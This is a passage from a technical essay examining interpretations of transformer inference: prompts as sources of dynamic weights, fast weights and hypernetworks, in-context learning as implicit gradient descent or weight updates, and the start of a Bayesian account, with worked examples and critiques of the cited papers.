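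Proposition 1 of the August paper generalises this. Under the proposition, the system of small networks and the usual matrix description are functionally equivalent for every prompt that fits in the context window. One can accept this equivalence and still question whether the redescription is useful and whether "weights" is the right word for everything it covers.

### Counting the dynamic parameters

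Giunti and Garavaglia go on to count the dynamic parameters. Each token contributes a key with $d_k$ components and a value with $d_v$ components in each of $h$ heads, which makes $h(d_k + d_v)$ numbers per layer. The two residual additions contribute two vectors of the full width $d_{\text{model}}$. With $N$ layers and $n$ tokens, the total is

$$D(n) = Cn, \qquad C = N\big[h(d_k + d_v) + 2d_{\text{model}}\big].$$

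For GPT-3, the formula gives

$$C = 96 \times \big[96 \times 256 + 2 \times 12{,}288\big] = 96 \times \big[24{,}576 + 24{,}576\big] = 4{,}718{,}592.$$

GPT-3 has about 174.6 billion static parameters, including its learned position vectors and the biases in its attention modules.

| Tokens in the prompt | Dynamic parameters | Share of the static parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.94 billion | 0.54% |
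| 2,048 | 9.66 billion | 5.53% |
| 37,003 | 174.6 billion | 100% |

(One version of the August paper prints 4,423,680 for *C*, which doesn't follow from its own formula, and so puts parity at about 39,464 tokens.)

GPT-3's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, too few for the dynamic contribution to come close to the static one. Giunti and Garavaglia write that the two may become comparable even with relatively short prompts, but this is not true of GPT-3, their own example.

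The two terms in the brackets are equal because GPT-3's 96 heads of 128 components add up to the width of the model. Each term therefore accounts for half of *C*, or 2,359,296 numbers per token. The first half is the key-value cache, which the software stores anyway, and the second half comes entirely from the residual additions.

Many newer models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The number of key-value heads then takes the place of $h$ in the formula. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, a width of 2,560, and 32 query heads that share 8 key-value heads of 128 components each. For this model

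$$C = 36 \times \big[8 \times 256 + 2 \times 2{,}560\big] = 258{,}048.$$

Qwen3-4B has 4.02 billion static parameters and reaches parity at about 15,600 tokens, well within the 32,768 that it handles without special adjustment. A current model can therefore reach parity, although GPT-3 could not. But the cache makes up only 29% of *C* for Qwen3-4B. Without the residual additions, parity moves to about 54,600 tokens, which is beyond that limit.

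It is also unclear what equal counts would show. Giunti and Garavaglia take the ratio of dynamic to static parameters to indicate how much each kind of processing contributes. The version with the smaller *C* goes further and compares about 100 pages of prompt with the roughly 1.5 billion pages on which GPT-3 was trained, as if the two contributed equally. But the number of parameters measures how much the network has to store, and is a poor guide to how much they affect the output. A prompt that repeats "the" 37,003 times yields the same number of dynamic parameters as a long novel cut to the same length.

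### The persona prompt

Their behavioural illustration comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's Turing test experiments. A human interrogator talked to a person and GPT-4.5 and had to decide which was human. In some tests, GPT-4.5 received a 187-word prompt describing the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. In the others, it received a 21-word prompt that only told it to convince the interrogator that it was human.

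By Giunti and Garavaglia's count, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 72.8% of the tests with the persona (185 of 254) and 35.5% of the tests without it (50 of 141). The gap appeared in both groups of participants, with rates of 75.5% and 42.1% among people recruited online and 69.2% and 27.7% among students.

Giunti and Garavaglia propose that the longer prompt led the model to construct different keys and values, and therefore different transformations, which then affected the later layers. The dimensions of $K^{\top}$ and $V$ also differ because the prompts differ in length. They present the example as an indication of the kind of effect that dynamic processing can help explain, and write that it is "not offered as a test of the framework".

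They are right to be modest, because any model that responds to its input should show some such effect. An actor given a character to play does better than one told only to be convincing, but this doesn't show how the actor's brain sets its connections. The size of the effect also has little to do with the parameter count. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's dimensions, but in a model with GPT-3's, a few hundred extra tokens would add less than 1% to the total. A 187-word soup recipe would add about as many dynamic parameters as the persona did, but it would be very unlikely to help GPT-4.5 pass for a teenager. The framework would need to explain why the persona's text produces transformations that make the model convincing, which would require looking inside the trained model.

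### Fast weights and hypernetworks

The idea that one network might set another's weights is older than the transformer. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces it to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who discussed "alterable synapses" in 1943. In the 1980s, several researchers criticised the fixed weights of artificial networks and proposed networks that combined slowly and rapidly changing weights. None of them had a way for a network to learn how to change its fast weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in the early 1990s.

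In Schmidhuber's design, a *slow* network, whose weights come from training, reads the input and generates changes to the weights of a *fast* network. The combined system is a *fast weight programmer*. In its basic form, the slow network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, just as an attention head does, and the fast weights change by

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad \text{output}_t = q_t W_t.$$

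(The general form first passes the keys and queries through an activation function.) The product $k_t^{\top} v_t$ is a whole matrix made from two short vectors. This avoids the need for a network large enough to output every weight of another large network, which would be impractical.

Irie and Gershman show that attention without the softmax is exactly this system. Without the softmax, a head's output is $(q_t K^{\top})V$, and since nothing nonlinear comes between the matrices, we can multiply them in the other order, as $q_t(K^{\top}V)$. The matrix $K^{\top}V$ is the sum of $k^{\top}v$ over all the tokens so far. In the two-token example,

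$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the query (ln 3, 0) gives (2 ln 3, 0), or about (2.2, 0). The context token *c* has dropped out, because its score was 0 and there is no softmax to turn that score into a weight of 1/4. However long the text becomes, $W$ keeps the same four entries, whereas a standard head has to store a new key and value for every token.

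So the exact equivalence covers a simplified transformer, not the standard one. According to Irie and Gershman, the softmax lets a head discriminate sharply among many stored items. "Linear" transformers replace the softmax with a function that permits the reordering. The original versions performed considerably worse in practice, although later variants have improved on them.

*Hypernetworks* are networks that generate weights for other networks. David Ha and colleagues introduced the term in 2017, and Irie and Gershman regard it as a rebranding of the core idea behind fast weight programmers. One popular version generates only a scaling factor for each row or column of another network's weight matrix.

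Even the comparison of the two kinds of parameter has a precedent. According to Irie and Gershman, Schmidhuber wanted partly to reduce the number of trainable parameters relative to the number of variables that change over time. Giunti and Garavaglia cite the main papers in this tradition and add an exact treatment of the standard architecture. They leave the softmax in place between two networks with dynamic weights instead of removing it. They also extend the description to the residual additions and work out the parameter count for the whole model.

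A recent hypernetwork shows what it looks like when text becomes weights in the ordinary sense. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, use one to improve an agent, a language model that carries out tasks over many steps. When the agent fails at a task, a supervisor model writes feedback on what went wrong. The hypernetwork turns this text, together with the agent's system prompt and examples, into two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ for each weight matrix $W$ that it adjusts. The agent's next attempt then uses

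$$W' = W + \alpha BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The agent itself no longer sees the text. It reads only the task instruction and the record of its current attempt.

Using Qwen3-4B as the agent, Wen and colleagues report success rates 13.9% higher than those of Reflexion, a method that puts the feedback in the prompt, on a set of simulated household tasks, and 18.2% higher on a simulated shopping site. The hypernetwork had been trained for the purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting the same information in the weights instead of the prompt. It does show that "the text became weights" can describe something engineers did to a model, with measurable effects. $W'$ acts on every token the agent reads, and continues to do so after the text is gone. Keys and values affect later tokens only through attention, and deleting them from the cache ends their influence, except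 through later tokens that have already attended to them.

### Which of these numbers are weights?

The word "weight" usually suggests something fixed that acts on a signal passing through it. In an attention head, both factors in each product come from the prompt, so the roles of signal and weight could be swapped. The score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the same whether the query passes through weights that come from the key or the key passes through weights that come from the query. In the second product, Giunti and Garavaglia treat (1/4, 3/4) as the signal and the values as the weights, which reverses the standard terminology, where (1/4, 3/4) are the attention *weights* and are applied to the values.

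There is a decent argument for treating keys and values, rather than queries, as the weights. Like trained weights, a token's key and value stay fixed once computed, and every later query passes through them, whereas a query is used only at its own position.

The argument doesn't extend to the residual additions. A module's output joins the stream once, at one position. Addition is also symmetrical, so we might as well say that the stream supplies the weights through which the module's output passes. Giunti and Garavaglia are consistent in treating the addition this way, because they treat a trained bias as the weights of an additive network too. But the same convention finds dynamic weights almost everywhere. A conventional recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time, updates its state by

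$$s_t = \sigma(s_{t-1}W_R + x_t W_I),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Irie and Gershman use it as their example of a network whose weights all stay fixed after training. Under the residual convention, however, the second term supplies the weights of an additive network that receives the first, so this network has dynamic weights as well. Another older design, the LSTM, multiplies its stored state component by component by a vector that it computes from the input. That looks like a multiplicative network with dynamic weights.

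Qwen3-4B has a similar step. Its feed-forward modules compute two vectors of 9,728 components and multiply them together, unlike GPT-3's. If we count one of these vectors as the weights of a multiplicative network, *C* rises from 258,048 to 608,256 and parity falls to about 6,600 tokens. Depending on the convention, the prompt supplies as many weights as the model has trained parameters at 6,600, 15,600 or 54,600 tokens, and we cannot choose between the conventions by observing the model's behaviour.

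Giunti and Garavaglia can answer part of this, because they attribute the transformer's novelty to more than dynamic parameters. SIDPP also requires that tokens influence one another and that the network process them in parallel. A recurrent network fails the parallel condition, and the residual additions are dynamic but not interactive by Giunti and Garavaglia's own classification. This version of their position is more defensible, but it depends only on the keys and values, so only the first half of *C* should be counted.

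### A blueprint and a circuit

A copy of GPT-3 with random weights would generate as many dynamic parameters per token as the trained model, but its output would be gibberish. So dynamic transformations alone can't explain why a trained model is good at language.

For the same reason, a defender of the "stochastic parrots" view could accept every equation. Training fixes $W_K$ and $W_V$, which determine the keys and values that each prompt produces. The model therefore learned its rules for adapting to a prompt, and these rules might be statistical regularities like the rest of what it learned. Giunti and Garavaglia claim that the novelty lies in how inference is organised, which is compatible with this objection but does not refute the parrot view.

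Giunti and Garavaglia also claim a more practical benefit. In August, they argued that many approaches to interpretability concentrate on static elements, such as learned weights, neurons and circuits, and so risk neglecting the transformations that a prompt brings about. They proposed that researchers ask which dynamic transformations a prompt generated, which networks received the resulting weights, and how these weights altered the later token vectors. By November they were more cautious, saying that the framework identifies dependencies that researchers can investigate alongside weights, features and circuits, but does not make the transformer transparent or give a complete causal explanation of any output.

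The complaint is fair about attribution graphs but less fair about the work on induction heads. In the "Dursley" example, a first-layer head changes the key at "urs", which is then compared with the later query. In Giunti and Garavaglia's terms, the output of one network has helped set the weights of another. This restatement is accurate and makes clear that the earlier head affects what the later one responds to. But Elhage and colleagues had already traced this dependency. They had to examine a trained model to discover that the key carries information about the preceding token, which they could not have learned from any description of the architecture.

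Giunti and Garavaglia call their description "mechanical-structural", and it does have parts, connections and an organisation, but the parts are those of a machine that *could* carry out the computation. The August paper contains two designs for the same attention head. In one, the networks compute scores for later tokens and a mask then cancels them. In the other, the networks never compute those scores. Both designs give the same outputs, and Giunti and Garavaglia say explicitly that they are comparing the designs in their diagrams, not ways of programming a computer. So the description does not identify a mechanism in the sense of the previous section.

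Giunti and Garavaglia suggest that engineers might use the description as a blueprint for hardware in which one component's output directly modifies another's connection, without the large matrix multiplications of present systems. They also suggest a possible biological counterpart in axo-axonic synapses, where one nerve cell's axon contacts the terminal of another and changes how much neurotransmitter that terminal releases. They present this as a direction for research and do not claim that the brain is a transformer.

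A circuit analysis makes more specific claims than Proposition 1. It would identify a particular transformation that the persona prompt builds, say in a few heads that make replies short and casual, and predict how the replies would change if researchers replaced the keys and values in those heads with ones from a different prompt. If GPT-4.5 kept writing short, casual replies after the replacement, the analysis would be wrong, but Proposition 1 would still be true.

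## Inference as learning: implicit weight updates and gradient descent

Giunti and Garavaglia treat the prompt as a source of weights, but they don't say whether those weights get better at a task as the prompt grows. A bolder interpretation is that they do, so that a forward pass trains a model on the prompt as an engineer trains a network on a dataset, and in-context learning is learning in the ordinary sense.

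Engineers usually train networks by *gradient descent*. They choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on some examples, and calculate its *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. One step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by its rate of change times a *learning rate*, $\eta$. The equations of a forward pass contain no such step. Anyone who views inference as learning must therefore either find one within the attention and feed-forward modules or show that the output is the same as if there had been one, and researchers have tried both.

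### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The simplest hidden step is in a construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The training problem is to fit a linear model $y = Wx$ to $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. With vectors written as columns, the loss and the change in the weights after one step from $W_0$ are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0x_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

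For a new input $x$, this step changes the prediction by

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This is a weighted sum with one term per example. Each term takes the amount by which the model falls short on an example and weights it by the dot product of that example's input with the new input. Attention without the softmax has the same form. So let each token hold an input together with its answer, and choose the head's matrices so that an example's key is $x_i$, its value is the shortfall $y_i - W_0x_i$, and the query is $x$. The output matrix multiplies by $\eta/N$. (The original construction stores the shortfalls with the opposite sign and reverses it at the end.)

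Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the answer to 3, with $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$. One step of gradient descent gives $\Delta W = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the new prediction is 3. In the attention head, the values are 2 and 4 and the query's dot products with the two keys are 3 and 6, so the output is also $0.1 \times (3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4) = 3$. This is halfway from the initial prediction of 0 to the correct answer, 6. The head only has to compute the effect of $\Delta W$ on the query, not $\Delta W$ itself.

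This shows what an attention layer could do. To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of new regression tasks, typically with ten examples each. They gave the constructed layer the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks and compared the two layers on 10,000 more. The predictions were almost the same. Two different algorithms could also make similar predictions, so the researchers compared the weights too. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same loss as either. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, both layers got worse in the same way.

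This is good evidence for a learned-computation claim, but the evidence weakens as the networks become more realistic. Models with two or five layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at each step. For five layers, the variant needed ten extra tuned numbers, and averaging the weights now raised the loss. Adding the softmax and layer normalisation made the match even worse. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

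### Mesa-optimization

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* in 2019 for an optimizer that arises inside a trained network. Engineers choose the training procedure, which is the outer optimizer, and that procedure may produce an inner one without their intending it.

The regression experiments had trained networks specifically to learn from examples, which is not how engineers train language models. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, came closer by training networks to predict the next element of a sequence. The elements were vectors of numbers, not words. In the simplest tasks, a hidden matrix turned each element $s_t$ into the next, so a good predictor had to estimate that matrix from the sequence so far. The natural inner loss for a candidate matrix $\Phi$ is

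$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

A gradient step on this loss requires pairs of neighbouring elements. After training, the networks' first attention layer formed these pairs by copying the previous element into the current position, so that each position held an input and its target. An induction circuit begins with the same step but then copies from the best match, whereas a mesa-optimizer fits a linear model to all the pairs.

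A single layer of linear attention, trained with ready-made pairs as input, learned to perform almost exactly one step of gradient descent on $L_t$. With six such layers, an expression with 16 parameters per head could replace the 3,200 trained ones, though the researchers found the expression hard to interpret as an optimizer.

For standard transformers, with softmax and feed-forward modules, the evidence was less direct. Linear decoders could read the next element from the activations more accurately in deeper layers and with longer contexts, as expected if each layer improved an inner model. The error of a seven-layer network also fell with context length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm. This agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the network. But least squares is close to the best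 possible method on these tasks, so any good method would have a similar error curve. The decoders also don't show that the network uses the information they read.

A mistake the networks make is better evidence. The researchers took the networks trained on sequences and gave them regression examples in the order input, answer, input, answer. A network that pairs every element with the next will learn from the correct pairs, but also from false ones that treat an answer as the input and the following input as its answer. With $n$ examples, there are $n - 1$ false pairs. The networks performed below the optimum, and their error first rose as examples accumulated, then fell. A least-squares model fitted to the same consecutive pairs showed the same early rise. Large language models sometimes show such a rise too, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that false pairs are one cause.

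### From small networks to language models

According to a later paper by Benoit Dherin et al., Zhang et al. and Ahn et al. have since proved that simplified transformers trained on problems such as linear regression can learn gradient-based algorithms and reach the optimum. Evidence from language models has been much less favourable to the gradient-descent interpretation.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, *some* weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that whatever weights ordinary pretraining produces do so for any well-defined task. The construction proves a case of the weaker claim, and the small trained networks show that training on suitable tasks can find such weights. Neither result is much evidence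 about a model trained on ordinary text.

They also argue that the constructed weights are far sparser than real ones. In a model with LLaMA-7B's embedding size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. I find this objection less damaging than it first appears, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction. Dense key and query matrices can have a sparse product, and a change of coordinates can make the product dense too.

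Another objection concerns the factor $\eta/N$, which depends on the number of examples. Shen and colleagues ask how a network with fixed weights could adjust this factor to each prompt, and they note that it becomes infinite when there are no examples. A standard attention head might produce something like $1/N$ without changing its weights, because softmax divides by a total that grows with the number of tokens. But the construction's proof leaves out softmax, so softmax can't be used to answer this objection.

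Their main argument is that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages the gradients of all the examples. If the two were equivalent, reordering the examples in a prompt would never change the answer, but earlier studies had found that it often does. Shen and colleagues confirmed the difference on LLaMA-7B by giving it eight news classification examples in ten different orders and measuring how much the output probabilities varied.

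This rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent in such models, but not with every learning algorithm, since gradient descent that takes one example at a time depends on order. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that models with a causal mask are more sensitive to order than prefix models, whose examples can attend to one another in both directions, and suggests that the mask may be responsible. If so, a network might carry out roughly order-free learning on representations that the mask has already made dependent on order.

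### Similarity scores in untrained models

Damai Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2023, with experiments on GPT-style language models. They compared placing examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples, and reported that both changed the model's internal states in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found problems with the similarity measure and the baseline.

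The measure is the cosine of the angle between the change that the prompt examples make to each attention layer's output and the change that fine-tuning makes. A score of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. But Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs to a standard length before subtracting the original output, so part of the original remains in both differences. Deutch and colleagues show that two random, unrelated changes of a suitable size would therefore score 0.25 instead of 0.

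They removed the rescaling and added a model with random weights as a baseline, which Dai and colleagues had lacked. Such a model can't learn in context, so its score can't reflect learning.

| Dataset | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The trained model is clearly ahead of the untrained baseline only on CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model scored 0.31 against 0.05 on SST5 and 0.25 against 0.17 on Subj, but it had no advantage on MR or CB. This comparison therefore undermines the first measure more than the second.

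Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the stronger claim. In a forward pass, what happens at one layer depends only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning, a layer's update depends on a gradient that has passed back through all the *later* layers. They designed a variant of gradient descent that trains each layer using only what is available at that layer. Averaged over six datasets, it raised the first score from 0.10 to 0.17 and the second from 0.27 to 0.34, but both are still low.

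These findings are compatible with the small-network results because "gradient descent" refers to different things in the two cases. Dai and colleagues meant changes to the language model's own weights. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, gradient descent updates a small linear model represented only in the activations. A language model could contain many such small models without resembling a fine-tuned copy of itself.

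### The effect of context as a change of weights

The other approach is to show that the output is the same *as if* the weights had changed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning without training*, without removing the softmax or restricting the prompt to examples. They ask what change to the weights would keep the output the same if a chunk of the context were deleted.

Let $A$ be the attention output at the last position without the chunk, and $A + \delta A$ the output with it. Ignore the residual connection for now, so that this vector goes straight into the first matrix of the feed-forward module, $W$. With the chunk present, the module computes $W(A + \delta A)$. To get the same result without it, we need a patch $M$ such that

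$$(W + M)A = W(A + \delta A), \qquad \text{or} \qquad MA = W\,\delta A.$$

Many matrices satisfy this condition. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A^{\top}}{\|A\|^2}.$$

The patch works because $A^{\top}A = \|A\|^2$, so $\Delta W\,A = W\,\delta A$ whenever $A$ isn't zero. It has rank 1, since it is a column vector times a row vector, and it has no effect on any vector orthogonal to $A$. Everything after $W$ receives the same numbers as before, so the final output is also the same. A change of this kind is called an *implicit weight update*.

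In the two-token example, removing *c* changes the head's output from (1.5, 1) to (2, 0), so $A = (2, 0)$ and $\delta A = (-0.5, 1)$. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the patch is

$$\Delta W = \frac14\begin{bmatrix} -0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -0.25 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

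The patched matrix restores the output that *c* had produced. The patch with rows (−0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) also restores it, as do infinitely many others. Dherin and colleagues get a unique patch only because they require the smallest one.

The patch also works only for this last token. Suppose the last token were instead one with the same key and query as *x* but the value (0, 2). The head would output (0, 2.5) with *c* in front of it and (0, 2) without *c*. The patch above leaves (0, 2) unchanged, so the new token needs a different patch.

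In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward module through the residual stream, so Dherin and colleagues need a second correction, which adds $\delta A$ to the module's final bias. Calculating the patch requires first running the attention layer with the chunk in place, since there is no other way to obtain $\delta A$. If the prompt contains examples of a task, $\delta A$ already contains whatever the attention layer extracts from them. The identity shows how to move that information into the weights, but it doesn't explain how the attention layer extracted it.

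In their introduction, Dherin and colleagues contrast their approach with circuit analysis and say that the computation with updated weights is "never performed on the hardware". Elsewhere in the paper, however, they call rank-1 updates "the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning". The two statements are hard to reconcile. The first is correct by the standards of mechanistic interpretability, because no component of the network stores the weight update and no intervention could remove it.

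They also point to a resemblance with model editing, in which engineers actually make rank-1 changes to feed-forward weights to alter a fact a model has learned. This resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the smallest change that corrects a matrix's output for a single input vector has rank 1 in any network.

### Extensions to realistic architectures

The first version of the result applied to the last token and the first block (one attention module with its feed-forward module). Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position, every block and the arrangement of layer normalisation that most language models use. Their general formula is

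$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^{\top}}{\|f\|^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the full input to the feed-forward module at position $i$ with the context, and $f$ is the input without it. They checked it on a five-layer transformer trained on two-dimensional regression, with sequences of 51 tokens, and found an excellent match between the predictions of the original and patched blocks.

The formula doesn't require $g_i$ and $f$ to be related to learning. Even if they came from two unrelated prompts, the patch would still turn one response of the module into the other. Innocenti and Achour's measurements of the patches are more informative than the match, because the measurements could have come out differently. Within a block, the patches for different positions were related in a pattern that looked similar from one block to the next. But the patches for the last token in different blocks showed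 no particular relation at any stage of training, so they don't support the idea that a single learning process runs through the layers.

Many current models have no biases in their feed-forward modules, so the second correction cannot go in a bias there. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, put it in the normalisation's scaling vector instead. They tested the method on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. For each new token, they computed new patches that absorbed the prompt and all the text generated so far. The patched model, given no context, reproduced the original's logits almost perfectly, although low-precision arithmetic made the basic version of the method unstable.

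These experiments confirm that the algebra holds in real models, which is useful for compressing prompts into weights, but they can't show that Gemma learns by updating its weights. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many updates would give the same output, and that in theory the final layer alone could absorb the entire context. They spread the patches over all the layers partly to keep each one small, so where the "learning" happens depends on a choice they made.

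### Any sequence of updates is gradient descent on some loss

Dherin and colleagues go on to describe the patches as a learning process. Keep the last token fixed and add the context tokens one at a time. Each longer context has its own patch, which gives a sequence of matrices $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$. They show that

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top}W), \qquad h = \frac{1}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

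Here $A(x)$ is the attention output for the last token alone, and $\Delta_i$ is $W_0$ times the difference between the attention outputs before and after token $i+1$ is added, times $A(x)^{\top}$. The update has the form of gradient descent with learning rate $h$ and a new loss for each token.

They concede in Remark 2.7 that any sequence of additive changes, $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, can be written as gradient descent. If the loss at each step is $L_i(W) = -\operatorname{trace}(G_i^{\top}W)/h$, its gradient is $-G_i/h$, so a step of size $h$ adds exactly $G_i$. A bank balance that goes from 100 to 130 and then to 90 follows gradient descent in this sense. With a step size of 1, the first loss is −30 times the balance and the second is 40 times the balance. The account isn't learning, so this form alone doesn't show that a system learns.

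The two-token example has one step, with $h = 1/4$ and the loss $w_{11} - 2w_{21}$, where $w_{11}$ and $w_{21}$ are the entries in the first column of $W$. This loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as $w_{11}$ decreases. It doesn't measure an error on any task, and writing it down required knowing the change first.

Dherin and colleagues argue that some content remains because the gradient has a specific structure. $\Delta_i$ measures how much each token adds to the attention output and is zero when the token adds nothing. This is true, but it describes the effect of attention and would also hold for random weights. A stronger argument is that, for linear attention with suitably chosen weights and a single linear layer after it, the implicit update becomes one step of full-batch gradient descent on least squares. This recovers the result of von Oswald and colleagues, which also depends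 on special weights. For ordinary softmax attention, the evidence is experimental.

### Testing the implicit updates

All of Dherin and colleagues' experiments use in-context regression, in which the model sees up to 100 input-output pairs from a random linear function of two numbers and predicts the output for a new input. In a ten-layer transformer, the original and patched networks agreed to about one part in a million at every block across 100 test tasks, which, as with Gemma, checks the arithmetic.

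The researchers also tested whether the implicit updates resemble fine-tuning, which they might not have. They calculated the implicit update after each new example in a trained one-layer transformer. Separately, they fine-tuned the same feed-forward weights on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. Both procedures reduced the test error in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in closely related directions. This suggests that the implicit updates track the task in a small model trained for the purpose. Repeating the comparison with random weights would show how much of the alignment comes from training. The same control changed the interpretation of Dai and colleagues' scores.

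They also replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network of comparable size. The identity still holds, since it applies to any layer that can take in context. With attention, each new example changed the implicit weights less than the one before, and the changes approached zero. With the recurrent network, they stayed large and erratic. Dherin and colleagues take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But adding an item to an average over $n$ similar items changes it by only about $1/n$, so a head that attended equally to everything would also produce shrinking updates, whether or not it had learned anything. The identity itself can't explain why some models learn better in context than others, because it holds for both kinds.

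Finally, they looked for a single patch that would work for many queries. They computed separate patches for between 1 and 100 sample queries, found the single matrix that best approximated them all, and tested it on 100 new queries. With more samples, the error approached that of the model with its full context. This result is closer to learning in the ordinary sense than the exact identity is. Shen and colleagues count an algorithm as equivalent to in-context learning only if it produces one set of weights that gives the right output for *every* test input. The objection about order doesn't apply to the exact patches, because they are as sensitive to order as the attention layer is. However, they don't meet this definition, because they change with the query. A single patch meets it approximately, though so far only in a one-layer model on a simple task.

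### Regression at test time

Engineers can also build the learning in. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a *mesa-layer*, an attention layer that treats keys as inputs and values as targets, and at every position finds the matrix $\Phi$ that minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i}\|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2$$

plus a penalty on large entries. It then applies $\Phi$ to the query. A two-layer network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer did better than the seven-layer standard transformers on their sequence tasks. In such a network, "the forward pass fits a model to the prompt" is a literal description of the code.

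*Test-time regression* (2025) extends this idea to a broad family of sequence layers. Each layer stores associations between keys and values, which amounts to solving a regression problem during inference, and then retrieves an output for the query. The layers differ in how they minimise the regression loss. Softmax attention is one of the *non-parametric* layers, which have no efficient way to update a compact memory as new tokens arrive.

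One step of gradient descent on the loss above, starting from $\Phi = 0$ with a learning rate of 1, gives $\Phi = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$. This is the same matrix that linear attention applies to the query, and Irie and Gershman call it fast weights. In the two-token example, this matrix maps the key of *c* to (0, 4) and the key of *x* to (2, 0), so a single step fits both pairs perfectly. If *c* had the same key as *x*, no matrix could fit both. Least squares would return the average of the two values, (1, 2), whereas the single step would return their sum, (2, 4).

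This derivation holds for any weights, so even a linear attention head with random weights takes one gradient descent step towards predicting its values from its keys, whether or not those values are the answers to a task. In the layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression tasks, the keys carried the inputs and the values carried the answers, but the researchers could establish this only by examining the trained weights.

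## Inference as updating beliefs about the source of the text

The learning algorithms of the previous section adjust numbers until they fit the prompt. But someone who already knows many kinds of text can get better at predicting one by working out which kind it is, without learning anything new. On the Bayesian interpretation, a transformer does the same. It learns about many possible sources of text during training, and in the forward pass it infers which of them probably produced the prompt and predicts what would come next.

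### Bayes' rule with two writers

Suppose that either Ann or Ben wrote a text, and that each is equally likely. When Ann mentions the season after summer, she writes "autumn" three times in four and "fall" otherwise. Ben writes "autumn" only one time in four. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing some data $D$:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

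Here $P(h)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. The *likelihood*, $P(D \mid h)$, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and the result is the *posterior*. If the first mention is "autumn", the evidence favours Ann by 3 to 1, so her posterior probability is 3/4. To predict the next mention, the reader averages the two writers' habits:

$$\tfrac34 \times \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.625.$$

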